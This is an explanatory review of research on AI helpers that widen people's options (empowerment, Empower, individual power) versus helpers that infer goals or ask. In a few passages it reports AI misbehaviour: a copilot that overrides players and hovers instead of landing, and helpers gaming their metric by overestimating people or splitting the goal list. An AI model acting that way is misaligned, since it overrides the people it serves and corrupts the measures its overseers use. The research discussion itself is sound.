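Myers and colleagues tested ESR in a grid where a simulated person tries to reach a goal and the helper can move obstacles one step at a time. With two obstacles, ESR eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' method, though it learned more slowly. With more obstacles, up to ten, ESR earned much more reward than Du and colleagues' helper, which did worse than a helper that acted at random. Two helpers that inferred the person's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version.

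The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
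| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR earned 21–40% more than the random helper. The reward-inference helper barely matched the random one in two kitchens and did far worse in the cramped room, where a helper that misjudges the task can easily get in the way. A method that does worse than random movement is a weak baseline, so these results don't show that widening a person's influence works better than good inference.

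In the ring-shaped kitchen, the ESR helper learned to wait until the person put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Following the person's lead in this way gives their action more effect on what happens next. But if the person had overlooked the nearly full pot, finishing that soup might have helped them more.

The experiments used no human participants. The helper also learned by trial and error while working with the simulated person, so a real person would get a lot of bad help while it learned.

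### Empower

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, applies the idea to programming assistants and avoids this trial and error by learning from existing code. These assistants suggest the next stretch of code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. A suggestion that runs too long may include a wrong assumption that takes time to find and fix. The method, called Empower, teaches the assistant where to end a suggestion.

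The method starts with a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model reads the part before the cut and estimates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that follows. The method adds up −log₂ of these probabilities and keeps the longest continuation whose total stays below a threshold η, which is the same as requiring the continuation's probability to be above 2^(−η). It then trains the assistant to produce that continuation and stop.

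Suppose the finished program contains this function, and the cut comes just after the word `for`:

```python
def add_up(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > 100:
            result += price
```

With made-up probabilities, and some tokens grouped together, the calculation might go as follows.

| Next text | Probability | −log₂ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price` | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
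| `in` | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| `prices:` | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| `if` | 0.20 | 2.32 | 2.52 |
| `price >` | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.52 |
| `100:` | 0.10 | 3.32 | 6.84 |

With η = 0.32, the value used with simulated programmers, the assistant learns to finish the line with `prices:` and stop, leaving the programmer to decide what to do with each price. With η = 4, the value used with real programmers, it continues through `if price >` and stops before the number, so it has decided for the programmer that some prices shouldn't count. In general, η = 0.32 requires a continuation to be at least 80% probable, while η = 4 allows anything above about 6%.

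Empowerment here is how much the programmer's next token affects the later text, and it can't exceed the entropy of that token. Predictable text therefore has little influence on what follows, and the programmer loses little by letting the assistant write it. But unpredictable text doesn't always have much influence. Whether a programmer calls a variable `total` or `result` may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program. The method would still leave that choice to the programmer.

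### Results with programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower with 18 people, who each worked on one of two Python problems. One problem involved a player walking across a grid with lava squares, and the other involved a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both assistants used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained with Empower. The other, Base-20, had no extra training, and its suggestions were cut off after 20 tokens.

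Most participants (78%) said they would most enjoy using Empower in practice. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of Base-20's. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. These figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from Base-20, so Empower's advantage was that it interrupted people less, not that it wrote more for them. After accepting a suggestion, participants deleted an average of 9.6 characters with Empower and 12.9 with Base-20, but Empower's suggestions were also only about half as long.

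Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people wrote better programs with Empower. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the threshold rule from that of extra training on programming problems, which Base-20 didn't have.

The simulated tests do include two trained baselines. One learned to write the next 20 tokens of a finished program and the other the next 10, regardless of where that stopped. A larger language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, acted as the programmer on 554 competition problems. The table shows the share of problems for which the final program passed every test.

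| Assistant model | Empower | Trained on next 20 tokens | Trained on next 10 tokens | Untrained, no length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 8.6% |

The 2025 version of the paper reports an average improvement of 192% over a baseline trained on fixed-length continuations, but the results in the table don't yield that figure. Compared with the 20-token baseline, the success rate rose by 151%, 107% and 93%, an average of 117%. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, omits the 192% figure.

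With a stronger simulated programmer, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the improvement over the best baseline ranged from 10% to 66%. Choosing the stopping point by predictability therefore seems to work better than choosing a fixed length. However, there is no comparison with a simulated programmer working alone. The programmer in these tests was a larger model than any of its assistants, so some of Empower's advantage may come from harming the programmer's work less than the baselines did.

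### Is predicting the next text a way of inferring the goal?

Ellis and colleagues describe Empower as a form of assistance that doesn't try to infer the person's goal. The training procedure supports this description in one important respect, because the language model that estimates predictability receives only the code before the cut, without the problem the code is meant to solve, a list of possible goals, or a reward function.

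But predicting what somebody will write is already a kind of inference about them, and the researchers' own instructions ask the assistant to "infer what the human wants" to write next. If b(g) is the probability of each goal given the code so far, then the probability of a continuation x is

P(x | s) = Σ_g b(g) P(x | s, g).

The threshold doesn't distinguish between two reasons a continuation can have a probability of 0.9. The continuation may be 90% probable whatever the programmer's goal is, like the rest of a standard loop. Or it may be certain under one goal that is 90% probable, and impossible under the others. For example, after somebody types `def is_prime(n):`, a model can predict several lines of code because the function's name reveals the goal.

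The assistant doesn't need to infer the user's goal to suggest the standard loop, and its occasional mistakes there can affect anyone. When it suggests code based on the function name, it has in effect inferred the most likely goal, and its mistakes consistently affect people who want something less common. For example, someone writing a deliberately slow prime test for a lesson would have to keep rejecting the efficient one.

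Unlike a helper in an assistance game, Empower stops when the next step becomes uncertain instead of planning toward its best guess. How much it can contribute therefore depends on how much of the work is predictable. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, the helper that acted only on confident predictions of the player's next action built far less of the house than AssistanceZero, which estimated the whole design.

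## The ability to reach possible goals

Suppose a helper can either unlock the cupboard or install a panel of sixteen buttons, each of which lights a different lamp, and nobody cares which lamp is on. The panel gives the person log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment and the open cupboard gives 2 bits, so a helper that maximises empowerment installs the panel and leaves the cupboard locked. The person can then choose among sixteen outcomes but can't get anything they might want.

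Heitzig and Potham instead measure a person's power by their ability to reach possible goals. For each goal the person might have, the helper calculates how likely they would be to reach it if they tried, and then combines the results. If the possible goals are to hold each of the four items, the cupboard affects this measure but the lamps don't.

### From one goal to many

A goal g is again a set of states. Goal-attainment capability, C(s, g), is the discounted probability that a person in state s would reach g if they pursued it:

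- C(s, g) = 1 if s already meets the goal.
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state that doesn't meet the goal.
- C(s, g) = γ_h E[C(s′, g)] in every other state.

Here γ_h is a discount factor below 1, and E is the average over the next state s′, given how somebody with goal g would act and how the helper will act. Suppose γ_h is 0.9 and the person picks the wrong item 5% of the time. At the open cupboard, their capability for getting tea is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If they first need one step to get up, it is 0.9 × 0.855, or about 0.77. Capability falls when the person is more likely to make mistakes or has further to go.

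Individual power combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on what they are. Making any goal more attainable increases power, and adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives more power, and neither does delaying every goal equally. Power over two unrelated matters is the sum of the power over each. Reliability also counts, so power increases if a goal that is already likely becomes more likely and an unlikely one becomes less likely by the same amount.

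The axioms do not fix the value of ζ, which determines how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which the table applies to the cupboard without discounting.

| Situation | Chance of reaching each of the four goals | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Open cupboard, no mistakes | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits |
| Open cupboard, wrong item 5% of the time | 0.95 each | 1.85 bits |
| Helper always hands over the tea | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
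| Open cupboard, labels removed | 0.25 each | −2 bits |

Removing the labels now counts as a serious loss. With ζ = 2, the figure for pure luck is as far below zero as the figure for complete control is above it, which is one reason Heitzig and Potham prefer this value. But a person who is equally likely to want any of the four items gets the right one a quarter of the time in both of the last two rows, so the 2-bit difference between those rows comes entirely from the preference for reliability.

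(The full definition also requires every state to meet at least one possible goal. The person's current state then always counts as one attained goal, and power can't fall below zero. The table leaves that goal out, as Heitzig and Potham do in some of their own small examples.)

The helper has no belief about the actual goal, so it gives every goal the same weight however the person has behaved. The 0.95 comes from the helper's model of how people with a given goal act. If the helper wrongly models everyone as able to read the labels, it will assign nearly 2 bits of power to someone who can't. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could favour such errors and lead to "wishful thinking", since a helper scores better if it overestimates what people can do.

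### How many options to offer

An empowerment-maximising helper would give people as many different options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's helper stops adding options at some point, because people make more mistakes when they have many to choose from.

Suppose the helper offers k options, each meeting a different goal. The person is Boltzmann-rational and values the right option at 1 and the others at 0, so they pick the right one with probability

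p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

All k goals are equally attainable, so individual power is log₂ k + ζ log₂ p. Adding an option increases log₂ k but reduces p. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and therefore

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6.4, and six options narrowly beat seven.

| Number of options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power |
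|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 4 | 71% | 1.02 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 12 | 40% | 0.95 bits |
| 24 | 24% | 0.50 bits |

The best number of options rises steeply with β. For a person who picks the wrong one of four items 5% of the time, e^β is 57, so the formula recommends 56 options. The person would then pick the right one only 51% of the time. Heitzig and Potham say their helper avoids overwhelming people, but with ζ = 2 it keeps adding options until the person succeeds only a little more than half the time.

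The limit also depends on ζ. If ζ were 1, there would be no best number of options, and the helper would always add more. Imagine 24 people who each want a different one of 24 jams. With β = 2, about six of them would get the right jam from the full range, but fewer than four would from a selection of six, because the other 18 jams would be missing. The chance of mistakes therefore justifies a short menu only if the designer also values reliability. Raising ζ from 2 to 3 would reduce the recommended number of options from six to three.

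### Evidence on choice overload

Psychologists have studied whether people do worse with more options. In the best-known experiment, which Iyengar and Lepper published in 2000, shoppers passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Of those who saw 6 jams, 30% later bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

Later results were much less consistent. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger selection was 0.02 standard deviations, or practically nothing, although individual studies found large effects in both directions. A repeat of the jam experiment in a German supermarket found no overload. People who already had clear preferences or knew the products well tended to benefit from more options.

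*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 99 results, found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult (for example, because time is short), people are unsure of their preferences, or they aren't really committed to choosing anything.

The usual test may also miss overload. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, point out that more people should find something they like in a larger selection. If 12% of shoppers would buy one of 6 jams, and their tastes for different jams are independent, about 40% should buy one of 24. Researchers who infer overload only when fewer than 12% buy from the larger selection would therefore miss it if 20% bought instead of the expected 40%.

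In their own experiment, Dean and colleagues had people choose among sums of numbers written out in words or take a default amount. People took the default less often from the full set of 12 sums than from the small sets on average, so the usual comparison would have found no overload. But they took it much less often from some of the small sets than from the full set, which shouldn't happen if extra options only help. Signs of overload appeared even when the number of sums rose from one to two. Dean and colleagues deliberately chose a task likely to cause overload, so the experiment shows that the usual test can miss overload, but not how common it is.

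A menu can also be too short. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people who could choose among 4 or 16 mental health exercises seemed more likely to do one, and were more satisfied with their decision, than people offered only one. Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024), in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, showed 240 students between 4 and 24 mugs. Satisfaction first rose and then fell as the number of mugs increased, as Heitzig and Potham's formula predicts. However, the purchase was imaginary, and the study measured satisfaction by whether students said they would have bought their favourite mug.

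This evidence supports the general idea that the right number of options depends on the person. Someone with clear preferences has a high β in the formula and should get a longer menu. But the experiments don't test the formula. Most shoppers at the jam table walked away, whereas people in the model always choose something and sometimes choose wrongly. ζ expresses how much the designer values reliability, so no experiment on shoppers can determine it.

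The evidence also creates a difficulty for goal-agnostic help, because people who are unsure what they want are the most likely to suffer from having too many options. Their preferences are also among the hardest for a helper to infer, which is why widening their options seems the natural alternative.

### Asking for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham use the same measure to work out when a helper should check an order. Suppose somebody wants the helper to do either A or B, and says the wrong one by mistake with probability ε. The helper commits in advance to acting once the person has made the same choice k times in a row, with one order and k − 1 confirmations. If the answers don't match, they start again. Each answer takes one time step, so the person's capability for getting what they want is

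C = γ_h^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k [1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k]).

The numerator covers the case where every answer is right, and the square brackets contain the probability that the answers don't match. With a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, C is 0.891 if the helper obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The helper should therefore ask for one confirmation, which reduces the chance that it does the wrong thing on a given attempt from 10% to 1%.

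For discount factors close to 1, the best k is about ln(1 − γ_h) / ln ε. A very patient person, with a discount factor of 0.9999, would have to state their choice four times. As the error rate rises, the number of confirmations first increases but eventually falls, because people who make many mistakes often fail to confirm a correct order. The helper eventually obeys, because the person couldn't reach either goal if it never carried out their orders. A helper that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

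The calculation assumes that mistakes in different answers are independent. That is reasonable for slips of the finger, but someone who has confused A with B will probably confirm the wrong choice. The model also includes the time confirmations take but not how annoying they are, so an assistant that followed it for every small task could be tiresome.

Confirmation works only if the person knows what will happen once they confirm. Heitzig and Potham also proved that, under certain assumptions, when a helper assists one perfectly rational person, publicly committing to its plan never reduces that person's power and usually increases it. For example, a helper that could offer buttons would label each one with the action the helper would take if the person pressed it.

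### What outcomes reveal about goals

People who reliably get what they want also reveal what they wanted. If someone leaves the cupboard with tea, tea was probably their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used this fact to connect individual power with empowerment. They define goal revelation as the mutual information between the person's goal G and the sequence of states ξ that follows:

I(G; ξ | s) = H(G | s) − H(G | ξ, s).

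This is how much an observer would learn about the goal, on average, by watching what happens. With four equally likely goals, it can't exceed 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A_h → ξ | s) ≤ empowerment.

B(s) is a minimum calculated from individual power. It holds if all the goals are equally likely and no course of events achieves more than one of them. An observer can then guess that the goal the person reached was the one they wanted. If people usually reach their goals, this guess is usually right, so what happens must carry information about the person's goal.

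I(A_h → ξ | s) is the information that the person's actions carry about what follows, given how people with the various goals actually behave. Goal revelation can't exceed this information because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Empowerment is the upper limit, as it was for effective empowerment.

These quantities can be far apart in the cupboard example. The table assumes four equally likely goals, mistakes spread evenly over the other items, and ζ = 1, which the theorem allows.

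| | Minimum from individual power | Goal revelation | Influence of actual behaviour | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on, wrong item 5% of the time | 1.63 bits | 1.63 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Labels removed | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Removing the labels leaves empowerment unchanged, as before. But the item a person gets no longer depends on what they wanted, so goal revelation falls to zero.

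### Influence without success

Because the inequalities run in only one direction, high individual power guarantees some goal revelation, and therefore some empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee either goal revelation or individual power.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a more elaborate version of the lamp panel. A person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three time steps. One helper blocks the rooms but lets the person flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with their goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or wait, so they have eight options at each of three steps, or 9 bits of empowerment. Another helper freezes the switches and opens the rooms. The person can then enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or enter none, which gives 13 possible courses of events, or about 3.70 bits. Empowerment is higher with the helper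 that keeps the person out of every room, and adding more switches or more time widens the gap without limit.

They think this problem is likely in any detailed environment because human goals are few and coarse compared with the states of the world. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust is.

Goal revelation avoids the useless switches but has a different weakness. Suppose somebody swaps the tea and coffee labels in the cupboard, and also swaps the labels of the other two items, so that everyone who reaches for one item in a pair gets the other. If people otherwise make no mistakes, an observer who knows about the swap can still tell exactly what each person wanted, so goal revelation remains at 2 bits although nobody gets the right item. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that no measure that stays the same when goals and outcomes are rematched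 in this way can guarantee that people reach their goals. In their example with two goals, goal revelation is 0.9 bits whether people succeed 90% of the time or never.

A real person would probably notice the swap after a cup or two and start reaching for the wrong label on purpose. The people compared in the proof don't adapt. That assumption is reasonable for a one-time choice, such as picking a pension, but less so for a drink they have every day.

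Individual power detects both problems because it depends on whether the person reaches the goal they pursue. Even so, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that an AI system could safely maximise it or either of the other measures.

They also looked at ordinary situations, without useless switches or swapped labels. The inequalities held in all 50,000 of the random situations mentioned earlier. On average, individual power guaranteed 0.274 bits of goal revelation, a little over half of the actual amount. The situations were divided into groups of 50. The situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of groups, and the situation with the highest individual power did in 41.8%.

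Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this agreement to a coin flip, but two random picks out of 50 would match only 2% of the time. On average, the situation with the most individual power ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Empowerment may therefore be a fair substitute where every outcome is something a person might want. In larger environments, with more actions and outcomes, the measures agreed less.

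Another of their results could help designers monitor an assistant already in use. They would need records of how often people reached the goal they were pursuing and how many of the listed goals a session met on average, intentionally or not. Suppose there are 10 possible goals, people reach the one they want in 80% of sessions, and a session meets two goals on average. A goal picked at random would then be met 20% of the time. The gap between 80% and 20% implies at least 1.2 bits of goal revelation. A decline in this figure over the years might be a sign that people were losing control. However, somebody has to record what each person was trying to do, and a goal-agnostic helper was supposed to work without that information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training an assistant to raise the figure, because the figure would then be unreliable as a measurement.

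### Who lists the goals?

All of this requires a list of possible goals, and some lists would lead the helper to choose the useless lamps again. Heitzig and Potham require every state to meet at least one goal, so the states in which a lamp is on must belong to some goal. A designer could put them all into a single goal, "a lamp is on". The panel would then be worth log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the helper would unlock the cupboard. But if each lamp were a separate goal, the panel would be worth 4 bits and the helper would install it. The formula doesn't determine which list is right. One of its axioms is that only the attainability of goals matters, so lighting a particular lamp counts as much as getting tea.

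Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others, and that somebody could manipulate it. As one solution, they consider making every state a goal, which removes the designer's choice and simplifies the computation. But then each lamp gets its own goal again. Power would also depend on how finely the model describes the world, as discrete choice did when the direction of a cup's handle counted.

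In a small test, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* placed a locked door between a simulated person and a green square. The helper didn't know that the square was the person's goal, and it treated every open cell of the grid as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, as one would want. But the grid contained little besides places to go, so a list of places was a sensible list of goals. A helper that maximised discrete choice would also have had a reason to open the door. A harder test would add a panel of lamps to the grid and check whether the helper still fetched the key.

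A designer could instead drop the axiom that treats all goals alike and give more weight to common ones. If each item in the cupboard had a weight of 1 and each lamp a weight of 0.001, the weighted sum would be 4 for the cupboard and 0.016 for the panel, and the helper would choose the cupboard. The weights would have to come from knowledge of what people generally want. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list of goals from language models, which have learned a great deal about human goals from text, so that the helper wouldn't need data about the individual. The helper would still rely on a guess, though about people in general rather than this person, and would serve someone with an unusual goal less well. It could also adjust the weights as it watched the person, which would make it partly an inferring helper.

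The helper shouldn't be able to change the list of goals, whoever draws it up. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a helper rewarded for individual power can exploit the choice of goals. If it could edit the list, it could split "a lamp is on" into sixteen goals and gain 4 bits without helping anybody.

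## When inference helps more and when wider options do

At the locked cupboard, one comparison settles whether to guess or to unlock. Let p be the probability of the likeliest item, ε the chance that the person takes the wrong item from the open cupboard, and c the value they lose by getting up to look. Fetching is worth p and unlocking is worth 1 − ε − c, so the helper should fetch only if

p > 1 − ε − c.

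With ε = 0.05 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.75. After the person takes one step toward A, the helper's probability for A is 0.70, so it should unlock. After a second step the probability is 0.94, so it should fetch A.

If a broken leg raises c to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.45 and one step is enough. If ε + c exceeds 0.75, unlocking is worth less than 0.25, so even a blind guess is better.

Clumsiness can affect the choice in two opposing ways. If the person takes the wrong item 30% of the time, the threshold for fetching falls to 0.50. But they may also walk less directly, which makes their goal harder to infer. If they step toward the item they want with probability 0.4 and toward each of the others with probability 0.2, the helper's probability that they want A is 0.40 after one step toward it and 0.57 after two, so the helper again needs two steps before it should fetch.

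If the person wants a fifth item that is next to A and isn't on the helper's list, the helper grows more confident in A with every step, even though fetching A is worth nothing. Unlocking is still worth 0.75, because the person can find the fifth item without the helper knowing it exists.

A helper can allow for this by giving some probability δ to an unlisted item, equally likely to be next to any of the four. The helper can't tell from steps toward A whether the person wants A or the unlisted item next to it, so the probability for A never rises above 1 − δ. If δ is more than 0.25, the helper always unlocks. If δ is 0.1, it will still fetch A after enough steps, and will be wrong whenever the person wants the unlisted item.

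### Preference for flexibility

Economists have a theorem that connects the value of options with uncertainty about goals. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and a single item from it later. The theorem covers anyone who can rank all the menus consistently and whose ranking meets two conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any part of it.
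- If adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them doesn't improve any larger menu that contains it.

With a finite number of items, a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a set S of possible future tastes, and a number U(z, s) for each item z and taste s, such that the person ranks each menu x by

V(x) = Σ_s max_{z in x} U(z, s).

The formula adds up the value of the best item on the menu for each possible taste. Ahn and Sarver (2013) give the example of someone who doesn't know whether they will want salad or steak for dinner. If the dish they turn out to want counts 1 and the other 0, a menu with one dish scores 1 and a menu with both scores 2. Someone sure of their taste would gain nothing from the second dish. The theorem establishes only that people who like long menus rank menus as if they thought about their future tastes, not that they actually do so.

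A helper can use the same formula on another person's behalf by putting its belief b(g) about their goal in place of uncertainty about its own tastes:

V(x) = Σ_g b(g) max_{z in x} U(z, g).

Fetching A gives the person a menu of one item, worth b(A). Unlocking gives them a menu of four, worth 1 before deductions for mistakes and effort. With those deductions, this comparison is the rule for the cupboard. So for a helper with a prior over goals, keeping options open and allowing for uncertainty about the goal are the same calculation. As b concentrates on A, the other three items lose their value.

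How much people value menus isn't enough on its own to determine b. Tea adds 0.5 to a menu's value whether there's a 50% chance that someone will want it and it would then be worth 1, or a 25% chance and it would be worth 2. Ahn and Sarver proved that if people correctly anticipate their own choices, an observer who also sees what they later choose can separate the probabilities from the values. A helper would therefore have to watch what people take from the open cupboard, as well as how much they want it open.

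### Without a prior

Some helpers have no basis for a prior. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, drop Kreps's second condition and keep only the first. They show that any such ranking fits an extreme pessimist, who values a menu by its best item under the worst possible taste:

V(x) = min_s max_{z in x} U(z, s).

By this standard, handing over A, or even three of the four items, is worth 0, because the person might want an item that was left out. Unlocking is worth 0.75 whichever item they want, so the helper unlocks. It would do so even after the person took ten steps toward A, because a Boltzmann-rational person might take those steps by mistake, so the other goals remain possible.

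The two approaches still differ here, but the helper can't do much without a prior. It can prefer a set of options to any part of that set and guard against the worst case. However, it can't decide between a door to tea and a door to engine oil, brake fluid and antifreeze, because neither set contains the other. Counting the items favours the second door, but only by treating all four as equally important.

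Heitzig and Potham's individual power weights goals equally in this way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that it has a Bayesian interpretation. If each of N goals has probability 1/N, individual power equals log₂ N plus log₂ of the average of C(s, g)^ζ. For the open cupboard with ζ = 2, this is 2 + log₂ 0.9025, or 1.85 bits, as before. The helper has no belief about the goal, but it ranks situations as if it considered every goal equally likely and never updated that belief. In practice, it differs from an inferring helper mainly in ignoring what the person does.

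Kreps's first condition also fails for some people. Someone trying to give up biscuits may prefer a cupboard without any, but the formula can't rank the smaller menu higher, whatever future tastes it includes.

### Assistance via Empowerment

*AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment), by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), was an early direct comparison of the two approaches. In its grid world, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, who moved straight toward a goal whenever possible. The helper could push the blocks but couldn't see the goal. One version of the helper inferred the goal from the person's moves. Another estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 possible sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different final positions.

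A third version used a measure that takes less computation and also works where positions vary continuously. The measure is the variance of the final states reached by simulated random sequences of actions. It is high when outcomes are spread out, whether or not the person's actions determine which one occurs, so it is closer to measuring variety than empowerment. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it can mislead when some states are noisier than others.

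The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
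| Infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Maximises the proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Inference was faster when the list of possible goals was short and right. When the list was long or wrong, the helper sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the helper learned nothing more and neither made progress.

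These figures give a rough version of the cupboard rule. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and each step subtracts 0.02. For a person trapped in the centre, maximising empowerment is worth about 0.90. Inference from two candidates is worth 0.95 if the right goal is among them and 0.51 if it isn't. Inference is therefore the better choice only if the list has at least about a 90% chance of containing the goal.

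The failures are partly due to how this particular helper infers goals. A person who walks up to a block and stops has given good evidence that they want what is underneath, and a helper with a better model of behaviour would use that evidence. The task also suits empowerment, because a person with blocks on every side needs at least one moved, whatever their goal.

### A copilot that wouldn't land

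Du and colleagues then tested the proxy with people in a video game where a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program received the player's last 20 inputs but no information about the flags, and it could override the player. It learned from a reward for landing in the right place. In one condition, the reward also included a small bonus based on the variance of the craft's position in ten random simulations.

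Twenty people each played 50 rounds with both copilots, without knowing how they differed. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 out of 7). They rated their control of the craft higher with it, but that difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions. According to their comments, the second copilot made the craft steadier and left them less control of the side thrusters.

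A simulated player who pressed the wrong button 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of rounds when playing alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot that had the bonus.

The study is good evidence that a measure of options can improve training. It doesn't test inference against wider options, because both copilots learned from successful landings and could get information about the site from the player's inputs. They also had the most useful information about the goal from the start, which was that the player wanted to land.

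When Du and colleagues made the bonus for keeping the player's options open too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft in the air can still go to many places and a landed one can't, so the copilot protected the player's options by preventing the landing the player wanted. The researchers found the right weight for the bonus, 0.001, by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 and counting landings, a method that required knowing that players wanted to land.

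### Later comparisons

When Myers and colleagues added more blocks to this grid, a helper using their estimate of effective empowerment did much better than helpers using goal inference or Du and colleagues' method. The advantage of widening options in these grids therefore depends heavily on how well the helper measures those options.

The experiments described so far don't compare either approach with a strong version of the other. Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero in Minecraft but didn't compare it with a helper that widened options, and Ellis and colleagues didn't compare Empower with one that explicitly inferred the programmer's goal. A fair test would give both kinds of helper the same task, vary how much of the goal is covered by the inferring helper's list of possible goals, and include people who sometimes change their minds.

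Newer work on inference has paid more attention to timing. *MindZero* (2026) describes a building game in which a helper watches someone assemble two coloured blocks and tries to speed them up. If the helper infers the goal late, there is little left to do, but if it commits early to the wrong goal, it loses time on the wrong blocks and has to change course. The cupboard case has the same trade-off, except that the helper can unlock the door while still unsure of the goal.

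### Asking

A helper can also ask which item the person wants. If the person always answers correctly, the helper can fetch the right item, which is worth 1. Before any evidence, its best alternative is to unlock the cupboard for 0.75, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 0.25. After two steps toward A, fetching is worth 0.94 without asking, so the penalty must be below 0.06. If people name the wrong item 10% of the time, an answer is worth 0.90, and the limit before any evidence falls to 0.15.

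Software designers have long valued questions this way, by how much the answer improves what happens next. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Horvitz's principles for interactive systems, which include considering uncertainty about users' goals and using dialogue to resolve the most important doubts when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built such a calculation into assistants based on language models. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the answer that each imagined user would give to a question, updates the weights, and scores the action it would take next. It asks only if

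expected value after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now.

A simpler method is to ask whichever question reduces uncertainty most. But a helper may have no idea whether somebody takes sugar, and the answer may still make no difference to which item the helper should fetch. On ambiguous factual questions, methods based on reducing uncertainty produced answers about as good as REVOIR's, but with the model GPT-5.4-mini they required 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

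In simulated cooking tasks, users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked. That lead seems to come from examples of other users' preferences, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues supplied in this version. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched the assistant that always asked, though it asked an eleventh as many questions. Language models simulated all the users, so the tests don't measure how tired real people get of answering.

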